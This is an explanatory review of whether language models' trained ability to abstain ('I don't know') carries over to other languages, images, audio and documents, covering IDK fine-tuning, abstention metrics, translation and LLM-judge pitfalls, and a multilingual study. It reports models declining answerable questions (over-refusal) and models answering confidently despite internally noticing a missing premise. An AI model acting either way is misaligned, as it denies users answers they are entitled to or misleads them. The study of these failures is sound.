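# Does a model's ability to say "I don't know" carry over to other languages, images, audio and documents?

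## What abstention is and what could carry over

In work on language models, abstention means declining to answer a question because the model does not know the answer or because the question has none. Developers teach models to abstain mostly with English text, but people also ask the same models questions in languages such as Bengali or Khmer, and about photographs, recordings and scanned pages. A model that abstains when it should in English text may or may not do so with these other languages and inputs.

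A vet prescribes a dog prednisone, a steroid, at 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the dog's owner asks a model, in English, how much to give. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this question as an example of one that no model can answer, because the owner has not given the dog's weight. The owner could instead ask in Telugu, a low-resource language (one with little text in the model's training data), or ask in English with a photo of the pill bottle's label or a recording of the vet's voicemail. The weight would still be missing in each case, and a good response would point that out.

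### Unknown questions, unanswerable questions and safety refusals

A question is unanswerable if the supplied material doesn't contain the answer or if no answer exists. The prednisone question is unanswerable, and so is a question with a false premise, such as which king ruled France in 1950. An unknown question has an answer that the model being asked does not know. Here, "knowing" an answer only means giving it reliably when asked the same question several times.

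A safety refusal can look much like abstention, but the model declines because its training has marked the request as harmful. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) compared the direction in which training on abstention pushes the weights of Qwen3-4B, an open model, with the direction in which training on safety refusal pushes them. The cosine between the two was −0.03, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. Qwen3-4B is only one small model, but the result suggests that a developer who sees a model refuse dangerous requests in Bengali has learned very little about whether it abstains in Bengali.

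Two numbers describe how well a model abstains. The correct abstention rate is the share of questions the model should decline that it does decline. The false abstention rate, also called over-refusal, is the share of questions it could have answered that it declines. A model that declines everything gets a perfect score on the first number and is useless, so both are necessary. (Abstain accuracy, the share of all questions on which the choice to answer or abstain was right, folds them into one.)

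### How developers train abstention in text

The usual method is IDK fine-tuning, which trains a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong. The developer takes a set of questions with known answers and asks the model each one N times, with some randomness so that its answers can differ. If fewer than K of the N answers are right, the developer replaces the known answer with "I don't know". The developer then fine-tunes the model on the resulting set.

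Here is the rule at work on three questions, with N = 10 and imaginary counts:

| Question | Right answers out of 10 | Label if K = 5 | Label if K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Japan? | 10 | Tokyo | Tokyo |
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | 7 | George Eliot | I don't know |
| Which river runs through Ljubljana? | 1 | I don't know | I don't know |

K controls how cautious the model becomes. At K = 10, the training set teaches it to decline a question it gets right seven times in ten.

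Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, used N = 10 and K = 10 on trivia questions with Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta. They changed one detail of the plain rule by labelling each question that counted as known with one of the model's own correct responses instead of the dataset's answer. By their standard, 45% of the test questions counted as known. Their counts work out to a correct abstention rate of about 84% after fine-tuning, but also a high false abstention rate of about 43%. Training on pairs of better and worse responses raised the share of all questions that the model answered correctly from 28.6% to 39.3%, but lowered correct abstentions from 46.2% to 38.6% of all questions.

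*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method that needs only one answer per question. The developer compares the model's answer with the dataset's label, then trains the model on the label followed by "I am sure" if the answer was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. The model learns to answer and then say whether it is sure. In a variant, the developer samples ten answers per question, measures how much they vary (their entropy), and marks the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure, without checking any answer against a label.

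Prompting is the easiest alternative. Cheng and colleagues instructed the same Llama model to reply "I don't know" to questions it could not answer. It correctly answered or abstained on 66.9% of questions, compared with 74.8% after fine-tuning. Another option is a confidence threshold, where the model attaches a score to each answer and the software withholds any answer that scores below a cut-off.

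More recent work trains abstention by reward. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, give 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and some value c in between for abstaining. A model with probability p of being right scores p on average by answering and c by abstaining, so abstaining is better whenever p is below c. But training on this reward directly could produce a model that abstained on everything, because once nearly every attempt is an abstention, there is almost no signal left to push the model back towards answering. Arora and colleagues therefore maximise (1 − c) log p<sub>S</sub> + c log(1 − p<sub>E</sub>), where p<sub>S</sub> is the chance of success and p<sub>E</sub> the chance of error. The logarithm becomes steep as success becomes rare, which preserves the signal. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, their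 most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered right answers by 3.1 percentage points.

Reinforcement learning may also teach abstention better than imitation does. *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study of questions about dates and periods, found that fine-tuning on worked examples alone made models overconfident. Adding reinforcement learning improved detection of unanswerable questions by 20%, though some overconfidence remained.

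### Four things that might transfer

Several parts of abstention could transfer: a trained habit, a training method, an individual decision or an internal signal. Evidence that one of these transfers is often poor evidence that another does.

If abstention transfers across languages, a developer can fine-tune a model to abstain only in English and it will also abstain in Telugu. Within English, abstention does carry over to new kinds of questions. Cheng and colleagues trained a model on one trivia set and tested it on questions about invented entities, which no model could answer. It declined 98% of them, although prompting alone reached 92%. Zhang and colleagues trained models on five datasets and tested them on a sixth, where they separated right answers from wrong ones better than ordinarily fine-tuned models did. But when they trained on some subject areas of a single dataset and tested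 on others, ordinary fine-tuning did better in two of six comparisons.

Li and Gu found that training a model to abstain on one problem can make it abstain in other subjects. They trained Qwen3-4B on a single arithmetic problem about the cost of a payphone call, with the opening rate left out. Over ten updates, the model learned to imitate a second copy of itself that had been prompted to abstain from unanswerable questions. Without that prompt, its abstention on unanswerable questions in mathematics, history and graduate-level science rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, while false abstention rose from zero to 3.2%. The gain disappeared when they trained on the same problem with the opening rate included. All of these experiments used English text.

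A method for teaching abstention can work in a new setting even if the habit of abstaining does not carry over. A developer can rerun the sampling and relabelling with Telugu questions, or with recordings, as researchers have since done for audio. There is good reason to do this instead of reusing the English labels. Cheng and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels built from two other models' answers, and its share of correctly answered questions fell from 28.6% to 18.4% with one set and to 8.9% with the other. Those labels marked what the other models did not know. If a model knows less in Telugu than in English, labels built from its English answers will similarly misstate what it knows in Telugu.

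Transfer of an individual decision is narrower. It means that the model abstains on a question in Bengali because it abstained on the same question in English. Whether this is desirable depends on the question. France had no king in 1950, so a model that spots the false premise in a question about one in English should also decline the Bengali version. With factual questions, copying the English abstention can lose a correct answer, because a model may have seen a minor Bengali novelist mentioned only in Bengali text. Conversely, a model that answers confidently in English may not know the same fact in Khmer, and it should then abstain in Khmer. A difference in abstention between two languages is therefore a fault when the question has a false premise, but for factual questions it depends on what the model knows in each language.

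The internal signal is a pattern in the model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) that differs between answerable and unanswerable questions. Researchers read it with a probe, a small classifier trained on those activations. Li and Gu found that a probe could tell the two kinds of question apart in Qwen3-4B before any abstention training, scoring 0.957 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After training, the model abstained nearly twice as often, but the probe's score was almost unchanged at 0.955. The untrained model had often spelled out the missing premise in its reasoning, and in 42.7% of those cases it answered anyway. Training cut that share to 4.5%.

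Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found the same split in five open reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before answering. The models abstained on only 17% to 54% of unanswerable mathematics problems, yet for most of the models a probe could classify problems as answerable or unanswerable with more than 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. A model could therefore have a signal for a Telugu question or a photograph but fail to act on it, and fixing that is different from fixing a missing signal.

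Abstention could plausibly transfer from text to images and audio because developers build many multimodal models from a trained text model. They add an encoder, a separate network that converts a picture or a stretch of audio into a sequence of vectors, and a small connecting layer that maps those vectors into the form the text model uses for words. The text model then processes the picture and question together, largely with the weights it uses for text, so a tendency to abstain stored in those weights may also apply to questions about a photograph. Transfer can still fail if the encoder loses the detail that makes a question unanswerable, or if further training on image questions that all have answers weakens the tendency. Other developers train a model on text, images and audio together from the start, so all three share weights, but this doesn't guarantee transfer either.

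### How well models abstain in English text

All of this presumes that there is something to carry over. Kirichenko and colleagues made the broadest check so far: 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and 20 models. They count a response as abstention if it refrains from answering directly, so a caveat or a remark about the missing information is enough. The datasets cover six situations:

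- questions whose answer nobody knows
- false premises
- questions on which the model's information is out of date
- matters of opinion
- missing context
- unclear intent

Results ranged from nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details to nearly perfect on a set of questions that nobody can answer. Size hardly helped, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well.

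Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average when Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The drop appeared even in mathematics and science, which the training had targeted. The researchers suspect that the reward is the cause, because it favours a definite final answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

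The models in that study, among them GPT-4o and o1, are now old, and some of the newest results are better. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) tested models on SQuAD 2.0, a set of English passages with questions that the passage may or may not answer, and gave the models an explicit way to abstain. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 8.5% of the 5,010 unanswerable questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 11.3%, and each wrongly declined only about 3% of the answerable ones. Many of the remaining errors may not be real errors, since a separate judge model rated over 90% of the disputed answers as supported by the passage. If the judge is right, the true error rate is nearer 1%. Open models without extra training answered 29% to 51% of the unanswerable questions, and fine-tuning reduced that to between 5% and 12%.

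Plain factual recall has improved too. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that rate for a then unreleased Google model on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions.

Models do much worse on multiple-choice tests that remove the right answer. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered 17% of such questions on a reading test and 38% on graduate-level science, while Qwen models answered 90% to 100% of them. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 194 questions about Arctic research, once with the right option present and once with a wrong option in its place, and let them abstain in both versions. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. ChatGPT Astra's abstention rate rose from 63.0% to 74.1%, and Claude Fable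 5.1's rose from 36.1% to 46.9%.

Some of the abstentions when the right option was present were surely justified. The questions concern obscure findings, and a model that can't identify the right answer should abstain, although the benchmark counts this as a false abstention. Language models also wrote and checked the questions, with no expert review. It is harder to justify how little abstention changed when the right answer was removed. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra abstained on none of the questions when the right answer was present and on 1.5% when it was absent. An equal score in Telugu would not be evidence that such a model's abstention carries over, because the model almost never abstained in English.

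## How to test whether abstention has carried over

Suppose a model abstains on 32% of a set of questions in English and on 46% of the same questions in Telugu. It may be more cautious in Telugu, or it may know less in Telugu and abstain just as well as it does in English. To tell which, a tester also has to determine whether the model should have abstained on each question in each language, and then rule out differences caused by the test itself.

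### Matched questions and answerable controls

The model should get the same questions in both settings, so that only the language or the modality (text, image, audio or document page) changes. This is hard to do cleanly. Synthesised speech, for instance, also sounds different from a real caller.

Every unanswerable question needs an answerable control, a near copy that the model should answer, to catch a model that declines everything. Kirichenko and colleagues made such pairs by copying existing mathematics and science problems and removing all the text before the final question from each copy. This takes little work, but a model may recognise the cut copies by their missing context. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, for which crowdworkers wrote over 50,000 unanswerable questions that resemble the answerable ones. A system that scored 86%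 on the earlier version, where every question had an answer, scored 66% on this one. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2024) applies the idea to images, for example by removing the right answer from the options or attaching an irrelevant picture.

For unknown questions, whether abstaining is correct depends on the model. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) counts abstention as correct whenever the model's answer would have been wrong. The tester therefore needs the model's answer to every question, including those it normally declines. In the paper's set-up, the model always proposes an answer before deciding whether to abstain, so labelling requires no extra prompting. If a model has learned to decline outright, the tester has to prompt it for a best guess. Each language needs its own set of labels, as in training.

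A model may also fail to notice that an answer is missing because it could never have solved the problem. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) separates this from a failure to abstain by removing the right option from multiple-choice questions and scoring abstention both on all the questions and on only those the model had reliably solved with the option present. Models still picked wrong options on questions they could solve. Over all the questions, they did so 9.9% to 52.2% of the time, even though the prompt said there might be no valid option and set a penalty for choosing an invalid one. The fairest comparison between two languages uses only the questions that the model solves in both.

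### The two rates and abstain accuracy

Once every question has a label, each response falls into one of four cells:

| | Model should abstain | Model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model abstains | TP (true positive) | FP (false positive) |
| Model answers | FN (false negative) | TN (true negative) |

"Positive" here means abstaining. The three measures are then:

- Correct abstention rate = TP / (TP + FN)
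- False abstention rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- Abstain accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Feng and colleagues compare languages by abstain accuracy, which can mislead because it also depends on how many questions the model would get right. Suppose a model would get 700 of 1,000 questions right in English, and 350 of the same 1,000 in Telugu, if it answered them all. In both languages, it abstains on 60% of the questions it would get wrong and 20% of those it would get right.

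| | English | Telugu |
|---|---|---|
| Would get right | 700 | 350 |
| Would get wrong | 300 | 650 |
| TP: abstains, would have been wrong | 180 | 390 |
| FN: answers wrongly | 120 | 260 |
| FP: abstains, would have been right | 140 | 70 |
| TN: answers correctly | 560 | 280 |
| Abstain accuracy | 740 / 1,000 = 0.74 | 670 / 1,000 = 0.67 |
| Score for always abstaining | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Score for always answering | 0.70 | 0.35 |

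The model separates what it knows from what it doesn't equally well in both languages, yet its abstain accuracy is seven points lower in Telugu. Abstain accuracy is wc + (1 − w)(1 − f), where w is the share of questions the model would get wrong, c is the correct abstention rate and f is the false abstention rate. With c at 0.6 and f at 0.2, this comes to 0.8 − 0.2w. The score falls only because w rises from 0.30 to 0.65.

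Other single scores have the same weakness and can lead to the opposite conclusion. Kirichenko and colleagues also report precision, the share of abstentions that were right, and F1, which combines precision with the correct abstention rate. In the example, precision is 56% in English and 85% in Telugu, and F1 is 0.58 in English and 0.70 in Telugu. A tester who used F1 alone would conclude that the model abstains better in Telugu.

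A test should therefore report abstain accuracy alongside the model's answer accuracy and the score of a constant policy (always answering or always abstaining). The English score of 0.74 is only four points better than always answering, and the Telugu score of 0.67 is only two points better than always abstaining. On any set of questions, one of the two constant policies must score at least 0.5, but some published results are far below that. One method that Feng and colleagues tried with GPT-4 had an abstain accuracy of 0.160 on a test of common sense in Malayalam, so doing the opposite of its recommendations would have scored 0.84.

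Even when the rates are equal in two languages, the model can be less useful in one of them. When the model in the example answers, it is right 82% of the time in English and 52% in Telugu, so a Telugu speaker still can't rely on its answers even though the abstention has carried over.

### Translation can change the right response

Even professional translation can make an answerable question unanswerable. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) found translation errors in MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems professionally translated into ten languages. One English problem asks how many girls are not in the scouts, while the German version asks how many are. In another problem, Tuesday became Thursday, which strictly made it unsolvable, but most models guessed the intended meaning and gave the expected answer. An abstention test that included this problem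 would score those models above one that noticed the error and said it couldn't answer.

GPT-5 at first scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English. After the researchers corrected the questions and the software that read the answers, the difference was 1.2 points. Their method favours small gaps, because they kept retranslating any question that most strong models failed until the models could solve it. It also doesn't work for unanswerable questions, which have no right answer to check against. If a Telugu translation accidentally supplies the missing fact, a model that answers correctly will seem to have failed to abstain.

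Machine translation is more common and probably worse. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied machine translations of English tests into 20 European languages. GPT-5.2 found at least one error in about 63% of the translated cases, although its markings agreed only moderately with those of professional translators. Models were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when the translation had an error, even after allowing for whether they had solved the English original. The ranking of models hardly changed. That is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but it doesn't help someone testing transfer, who needs to measure the gap between English and the other language.

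Feng and colleagues used machine translations of two English tests, MMLU and HellaSwag, so some of the language gap they measured may come from translation. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) warns that older translation tools may not be good enough for such tests and that translating without context can introduce inconsistencies, particularly in low-resource languages.

Translation can also change the proportion of unanswerable questions. *Reading Comprehension in Czech via Machine Translation and Cross-lingual Transfer* (2020) describes a Czech version of SQuAD 2.0 whose makers dropped a question if they couldn't find its translated answer in the translated passage. They kept all the unanswerable questions, which had no answer to find. *Finnish SQuAD* (2025) gives the original's public counts as 92,749 answerable and 49,434 unanswerable questions. Together, the two papers' figures imply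 that the unanswerable share rose from about 35% to about 42%. A model that always abstained would therefore score about seven points higher on the Czech set than on the English one. Dropping the same questions from the English set would fix this.

A tester can check directly whether a translated passage answers the same questions as the original. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (Aperstein, Gottlib and colleagues, 2025) treats two texts as equivalent if they answer the same questions, and uses a strong model to filter out rewritten passages that fail this test. The paper worked with English paraphrases, but the idea suits translation. The tester can put each question to both passages and flag every item where only one of them supplies an answer. A speaker of the language should then review the flagged items, because dropping them automatically would leave only the questions that the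 filtering model handles well in, say, Telugu, which would make the test too easy.

### "None of the above" gives a hint

Multiple-choice tests often measure abstention by including "none of the above" or "unknown" among the options. This makes scoring easy but hints to the model that abstaining may be the right choice. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* compares two formats using questions about the same long passages. In both, the same right answers were removed to make some questions unanswerable. In one format, the model matched several questions to a shared pool of options, and only the instructions told it that it could leave a question unmatched. In the other, each question had its own options, including "none of these". With that option printed, all eleven models answered fewer of the unanswerable questions, but ten also declined more of the answerable ones. Qwen3-32B answered 52%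 of the unanswerable questions, down from 99%, while its false abstention rate rose from zero to 11%.

Adding an answer option can draw a model away from the correct answer, whatever the option is called. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three recent models on logic problems, first with the options "true" and "false", then with "unknown" added. Every problem had a definite answer, but the models chose "unknown" 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. Replacing "unknown" with a random word such as "cerulean" had almost the same effect, and one model wrote that it would use "cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. On ordinary four-option questions, the added option made little difference.

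The format increased abstention, but uncertainty still affected which questions the models declined. Ling and colleagues are therefore only partly right to conclude that the models were declining questions they could answer. When they removed the extra option and asked the declined questions again, the models got about 66% right. Guessing gets 50% on a two-way question, so a model could score 66% by knowing about a third of the answers and guessing the rest. The models had scored about 79% on the full set, so the questions they declined were harder than average.

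A tester who must use multiple-choice options should offer "none of the above" both beside the right answer and as the only valid choice, because either result alone would be misleading. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) does this with photographs. When the option was added beside the right answer, the accuracy of one model, InternVL2.5-8B, fell from 61.4% to 55.7% on a set of bird pictures. When it was the only valid choice, the model chose it only 17.7% of the time.

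Translation can also distort a test of transfer, because the wording of a translated "none of the above" may make a model more or less likely to choose it than the English phrase. Free-form answers avoid this problem and are closer to what users see, but the tester must then decide which responses count as abstentions.

### Recognising an abstention in another language

The easiest way to detect abstention is to search responses for phrases such as "I'm unable to". Lists of such phrases are unreliable even in English. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) had to add phrases for particular models, and it acknowledges that the wording varies between languages. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), the original search pattern missed English refusals with a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. An English list would find almost nothing in Telugu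 script, so the measured abstention rate would be close to zero however often the model abstained.

Many abstentions contain no stock phrase such as "I don't know". The grading instructions in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) count a reply that there is no single objective answer as an abstention on a question of opinion. On the prednisone question, the model should point out that the dog's weight is missing. Recording the reason for each abstention is also useful, because a model that replies "I can't read Telugu" has not judged the question itself.

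Software that looks for answers can fail in the same way. Peter and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B scored 45.2% on the Bengali mathematics problems, partly because the scoring software could not read Bengali numerals. With better software, its score on the same questions was 86.4%. In an abstention test, each correct answer misread as wrong would make it look as if the model should have declined the question.

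Most recent studies use another language model as a judge. Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of responses, but their tests were in English. The judge's prompt, which Li and Gu reproduce, also includes the label for whether the model should abstain. Testers should leave this label out, because a judge that can't understand a Telugu response well may rely on it and make the model look better than it is.

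A weak judge can also make abstention look as if it has failed to transfer. The model in the earlier example has true rates of 60% and 20% in both languages. If the judge classifies 88% of English responses correctly but only 70% of Telugu ones, and is equally accurate on abstentions and answers, the measured rates would be 57.6% and 27.2% in English, and 54% and 38% in Telugu. The gap would be about 30 points in English and 16 in Telugu, even though the model behaves the same way in both.

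If s is the judge's accuracy, the true rate is (measured rate − (1 − s)) / (2s − 1), which recovers 60% and 20% in both languages. If the judge makes one kind of error more often than the other, the correction needs both error rates. Estimating s requires human labels in the language being tested. With 200 labelled responses and a judge that is right 70% of the time, the estimate of s has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

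*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested how consistently five models, including GPT-4o, judged reference answers in 25 languages. All the answers were correct, so a perfect judge would have approved every one. Agreement between languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was lowest for low-resource languages such as Telugu. Kappa sometimes overstates the problem, because it gives little credit for agreement when nearly all the verdicts are the same. For example, GPT-3.5 approved 97.7% of the reading-comprehension answers, yet its kappa was 0.14. The mathematics results are more worrying, because the judges approved only 56% to 85% of the correct answers.

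A majority vote of three open models protected against choosing a bad judge, but did not always beat the best of the three. On reading comprehension, the vote's kappa was 0.32, compared with 0.07 for the worst model and 0.36 for the best. These models are now old, and Fu and Liu did not test abstentions, which may be easier to recognise than correct mathematics. Their results are still a good reason to check a judge in each language, but can't be used to estimate how badly it will do.

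Researchers often don't check an LLM judge against human labels in the language they are testing. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used such judges. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes that language was English. One team built a judge for five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English, where it was least likely to fail.

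### Comparing the same questions

Matched questions allow a paired test, which is more sensitive than comparing two averages. McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the model's decision was right in one language and wrong in the other. Suppose that, out of 300 unanswerable questions, the model abstains on 60 only in English and on 35 only in Telugu. The statistic is (60 − 35)² / (60 + 35), or about 6.6. A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the model were equally likely to abstain in both languages. For unknown questions, the test should include only those with the same label in both languages.

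A tester who tries ten languages will probably find some differences by luck. The Holm–Bonferroni correction deals with this by requiring the smallest of the ten p-values to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) uses both tools on safety refusals, comparing the same French and German prompts with and without an opening that mentions a supreme court. One model, Apertus, showed a much weaker effect in German. The researchers then read its German non-refusals and confirmed that it had complied, so undetected refusal phrases did not cause the weaker effect.

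### A checklist

1. Use the same questions in both settings, and if one version is faulty, drop both.
2. Pair each unanswerable question with an answerable control, and ask a speaker of the language to check the two.
3. Get the model's best guess at every question in each language.
4. Prefer free-form answers, and report the format with the results.
5. Label about 200 responses per language by hand to measure the judge's errors.
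6. Report both abstention rates and answer accuracy. Show abstain accuracy only beside the two constant policies.
7. Test the difference on matched pairs, and correct for the number of languages.

### Before and after training

These tests measure how well one model abstains in two settings. They do not show that English training caused the abstention in Telugu, because the model may have abstained there before that training. To show that the training transferred, the tester needs to run the Telugu test on the same model before and after training it to abstain on English text.

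Suppose training raises the correct abstention rate in Telugu from 20% to 45%. If the false abstention rate rises from 5% to 10%, the gap between the two rates grows from 15 points to 35, and the model has become better at choosing when to abstain. If the false abstention rate instead rises from 5% to 30%, the gap stays at 15 points, and the model has only become more reluctant to answer in Telugu.

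A third version of the model, fine-tuned on similar English questions but not trained to abstain, would show whether fine-tuning alone has the same effect. Li and Gu used a similar control in English when they restored the opening rate to the payphone problem. The tester should also measure Telugu answer accuracy before and after the English training, in case it has damaged what the model knows in Telugu.

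The same design works for photographs, recordings and scanned pages, but researchers who train models to abstain often use only English text. Zhou and colleagues, for example, trained and tested their models only in English and left other languages to future work.

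## How abstention developed in English performs in other languages

Feng and colleagues ran what they describe as the first study of abstention beyond English. They applied nine existing methods, most of them previously tested only in English, to machine translations of MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Each language had about 800 test questions and another 200 for tuning. The main results cover GPT-4 and Aya-13B, an open model built for many languages, and ChatGPT appears in follow-up experiments.

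The study compared eight high-resource languages (Russian, German, Chinese, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch and Vietnamese) with seven low-resource ones (Bengali, Tamil, Nepali, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu and Kannada). English is in neither group, so the gaps below are between languages like German and languages like Telugu. The gap between English and the low-resource languages may be wider. All seven low-resource languages are South Asian, so the results are weaker evidence about low-resource languages from other regions, such as Khmer and Lao.

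The nine methods were:

- **Token probability:** the software withholds an answer if the model's probability for it is below a cut-off.
- **Temperature scaling:** the same, after rescaling the probabilities.
- **Stated confidence:** the model writes down how likely its answer is to be right, and the software applies a cut-off to that number.
- **Instruction tuning:** the developer trains the model to abstain, in a form of IDK fine-tuning.
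- **Self-reflection:** the model marks its own answer as true or false.
- **More information:** the model abstains if it replies that it needs more information.
- **English decision:** the software translates the question into English, and the model's decision there also applies to the original language.
- **Self-consistency:** the model answers several times and abstains if its most common answer gets too few votes.
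- **Conflicting passages:** the model reads passages that support other answers and abstains if it usually changes its mind.

The paper's headline result is that abstain accuracy was up to 20.5 percentage points lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. The largest gap was for Aya-13B on HellaSwag with the "more information" method, where accuracy fell from 0.615 to 0.410. Across the existing methods, Aya-13B's accuracy fell by an average of 8.4 points.

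GPT-4 had larger falls than the headline suggests. Its abstain accuracy with the seven methods that work without token probabilities was:

| Method | MMLU, high-resource | MMLU, low-resource | HellaSwag, high-resource | HellaSwag, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.432 | 0.487 | 0.536 | 0.376 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.789 | 0.473 | 0.656 | 0.330 |
| Self-reflection | 0.686 | 0.589 | 0.658 | 0.449 |
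| More information | 0.694 | 0.619 | 0.386 | 0.515 |
| English decision | 0.764 | 0.621 | 0.538 | 0.576 |
| Self-consistency | 0.735 | 0.591 | 0.759 | 0.566 |
| Conflicting passages | 0.730 | 0.589 | 0.639 | 0.550 |

Scores fell by an average of about 12 points on each of the two tests, although three of the fourteen scores rose. Instruction tuning's scores fell by more than 30 points on both.

### How much of the gap is missing knowledge

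Abstain accuracy can fall just because a model knows less in a language, as in the earlier Telugu example. Checking for this requires the model's answer accuracy, which Feng and colleagues show only in a chart. For Aya-13B on MMLU, however, it can be calculated from two scores they report as numbers. Abstain accuracy is (TP + TN) / total. Effective reliability is the number of right answers given minus the number of wrong answers given, divided by the number of questions, or (TN − FN) / total. Subtracting effective reliability from abstain accuracy leaves (TP + FN) / total, the share of questions the model would get wrong.

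With the token probability method, this comes to 0.567 + 0.027 = 0.594 in high-resource languages and 0.542 + 0.122 = 0.664 in low-resource ones. The totals for temperature scaling, self-reflection and conflicting passages are within 0.002 of these. Aya-13B would therefore get about 41% of the questions right in high-resource languages and 34% in low-resource ones.

Given these figures, a model that always abstained would have scored 0.664 in the low-resource languages, more than any method in the study achieved with Aya-13B, including the remedy Feng and colleagues propose. A cut-off can be set so high that the model never answers, so a well-chosen one should do at least about as well as always abstaining. Token probability scored only 0.542, which suggests that badly chosen cut-offs account for some of the poor results.

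Missing knowledge explains the whole drop in self-reflection's abstain accuracy, from 0.410 to 0.337. These scores almost exactly match the model's answer accuracy in each group, because Aya-13B marked nearly all of its own answers as true and so hardly ever abstained in any language. The method failed even in German and French, and it scored lower in Telugu only because the model got more answers wrong there.

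For stated confidence, however, abstain accuracy fell by 12.7 points, from 0.613 to 0.486. Tossing a coin would have scored about 0.5. If the correct and false abstention rates had stayed the same, a 7-point rise in the share of wrong answers could have lowered abstain accuracy by at most 7 points. At least 5 points of the fall must therefore come from worse decisions about when to abstain.

Feng and colleagues found the cause in Aya-13B's confidence scores, which varied in high-resource languages but were the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question in low-resource ones. No cut-off can separate right answers from wrong ones when they all have the same score. A developer can check for this in minutes, without labelled answers, by plotting the scores in each language.

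The conflicting-passages method was the steadiest with Aya-13B, scoring 0.564 in both groups on MMLU, and 0.536 and 0.540 on HellaSwag. But it was equally weak in both groups on MMLU, where always abstaining would have scored higher.

### Which languages and topics did worst

The average score across models, tests and methods was 0.484 for Tamil and 0.492 for Malayalam, compared with 0.520 for all seven low-resource languages. Feng and colleagues describe these two languages as consistently the most challenging and suggest that the models were trained on too little text in them.

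The GPT-4 results on HellaSwag are less uniform than that. In Malayalam, abstain accuracy was 0.160 with instruction tuning and 0.673 with self-consistency, compared with 0.552 and 0.508 in Bengali. The wide spread in Malayalam would be expected if GPT-4 could answer very few of the questions correctly, because a method that rarely made it abstain would score very badly and one that often did would score well. When scores within one language vary this much, answer accuracy is worth checking before attributing the spread to the abstention method.

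The gap also varied by subject on MMLU. It was widest in subjects such as US history, European history and US foreign policy, and narrowest in others such as logical fallacies, high-school physics and electrical engineering. Feng and colleagues conclude that culture is a driving factor in abstention across languages, and that today's West-centric models should draw more on other cultures.

That is plausible, but the differences between subjects may reflect what the models know more than how well they abstain, because abstain accuracy depends on both. Either way, a test of translated science questions would probably make abstention seem to transfer better than it does on questions people ask about history, law or politics.

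Feng and colleagues also used Belebele, a reading-comprehension test with parallel questions in 122 languages and variants, this time with a middle group of eleven languages that included Indonesian, Arabic and Hungarian. Token probability scored 0.803 in high-resource languages, 0.755 in the middle group and 0.360 in low-resource languages. Instruction tuning scored almost the same, at 0.804, 0.753 and 0.370. Nearly all of the loss on this test was in the low-resource languages, so developers have much less reason to worry about users who write in Indonesian than about those who write in Kannada.

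The score for stated confidence went the other way on Belebele, rising from 0.437 in high-resource languages to 0.616 in low-resource ones. It is more likely that the model abstained often in every language than that it judged its own answers better in Kannada than in German. Frequent abstention would have lowered the score in German, where the model was usually right, and raised it in Kannada, where it was usually wrong.

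### Training a model to abstain in English only

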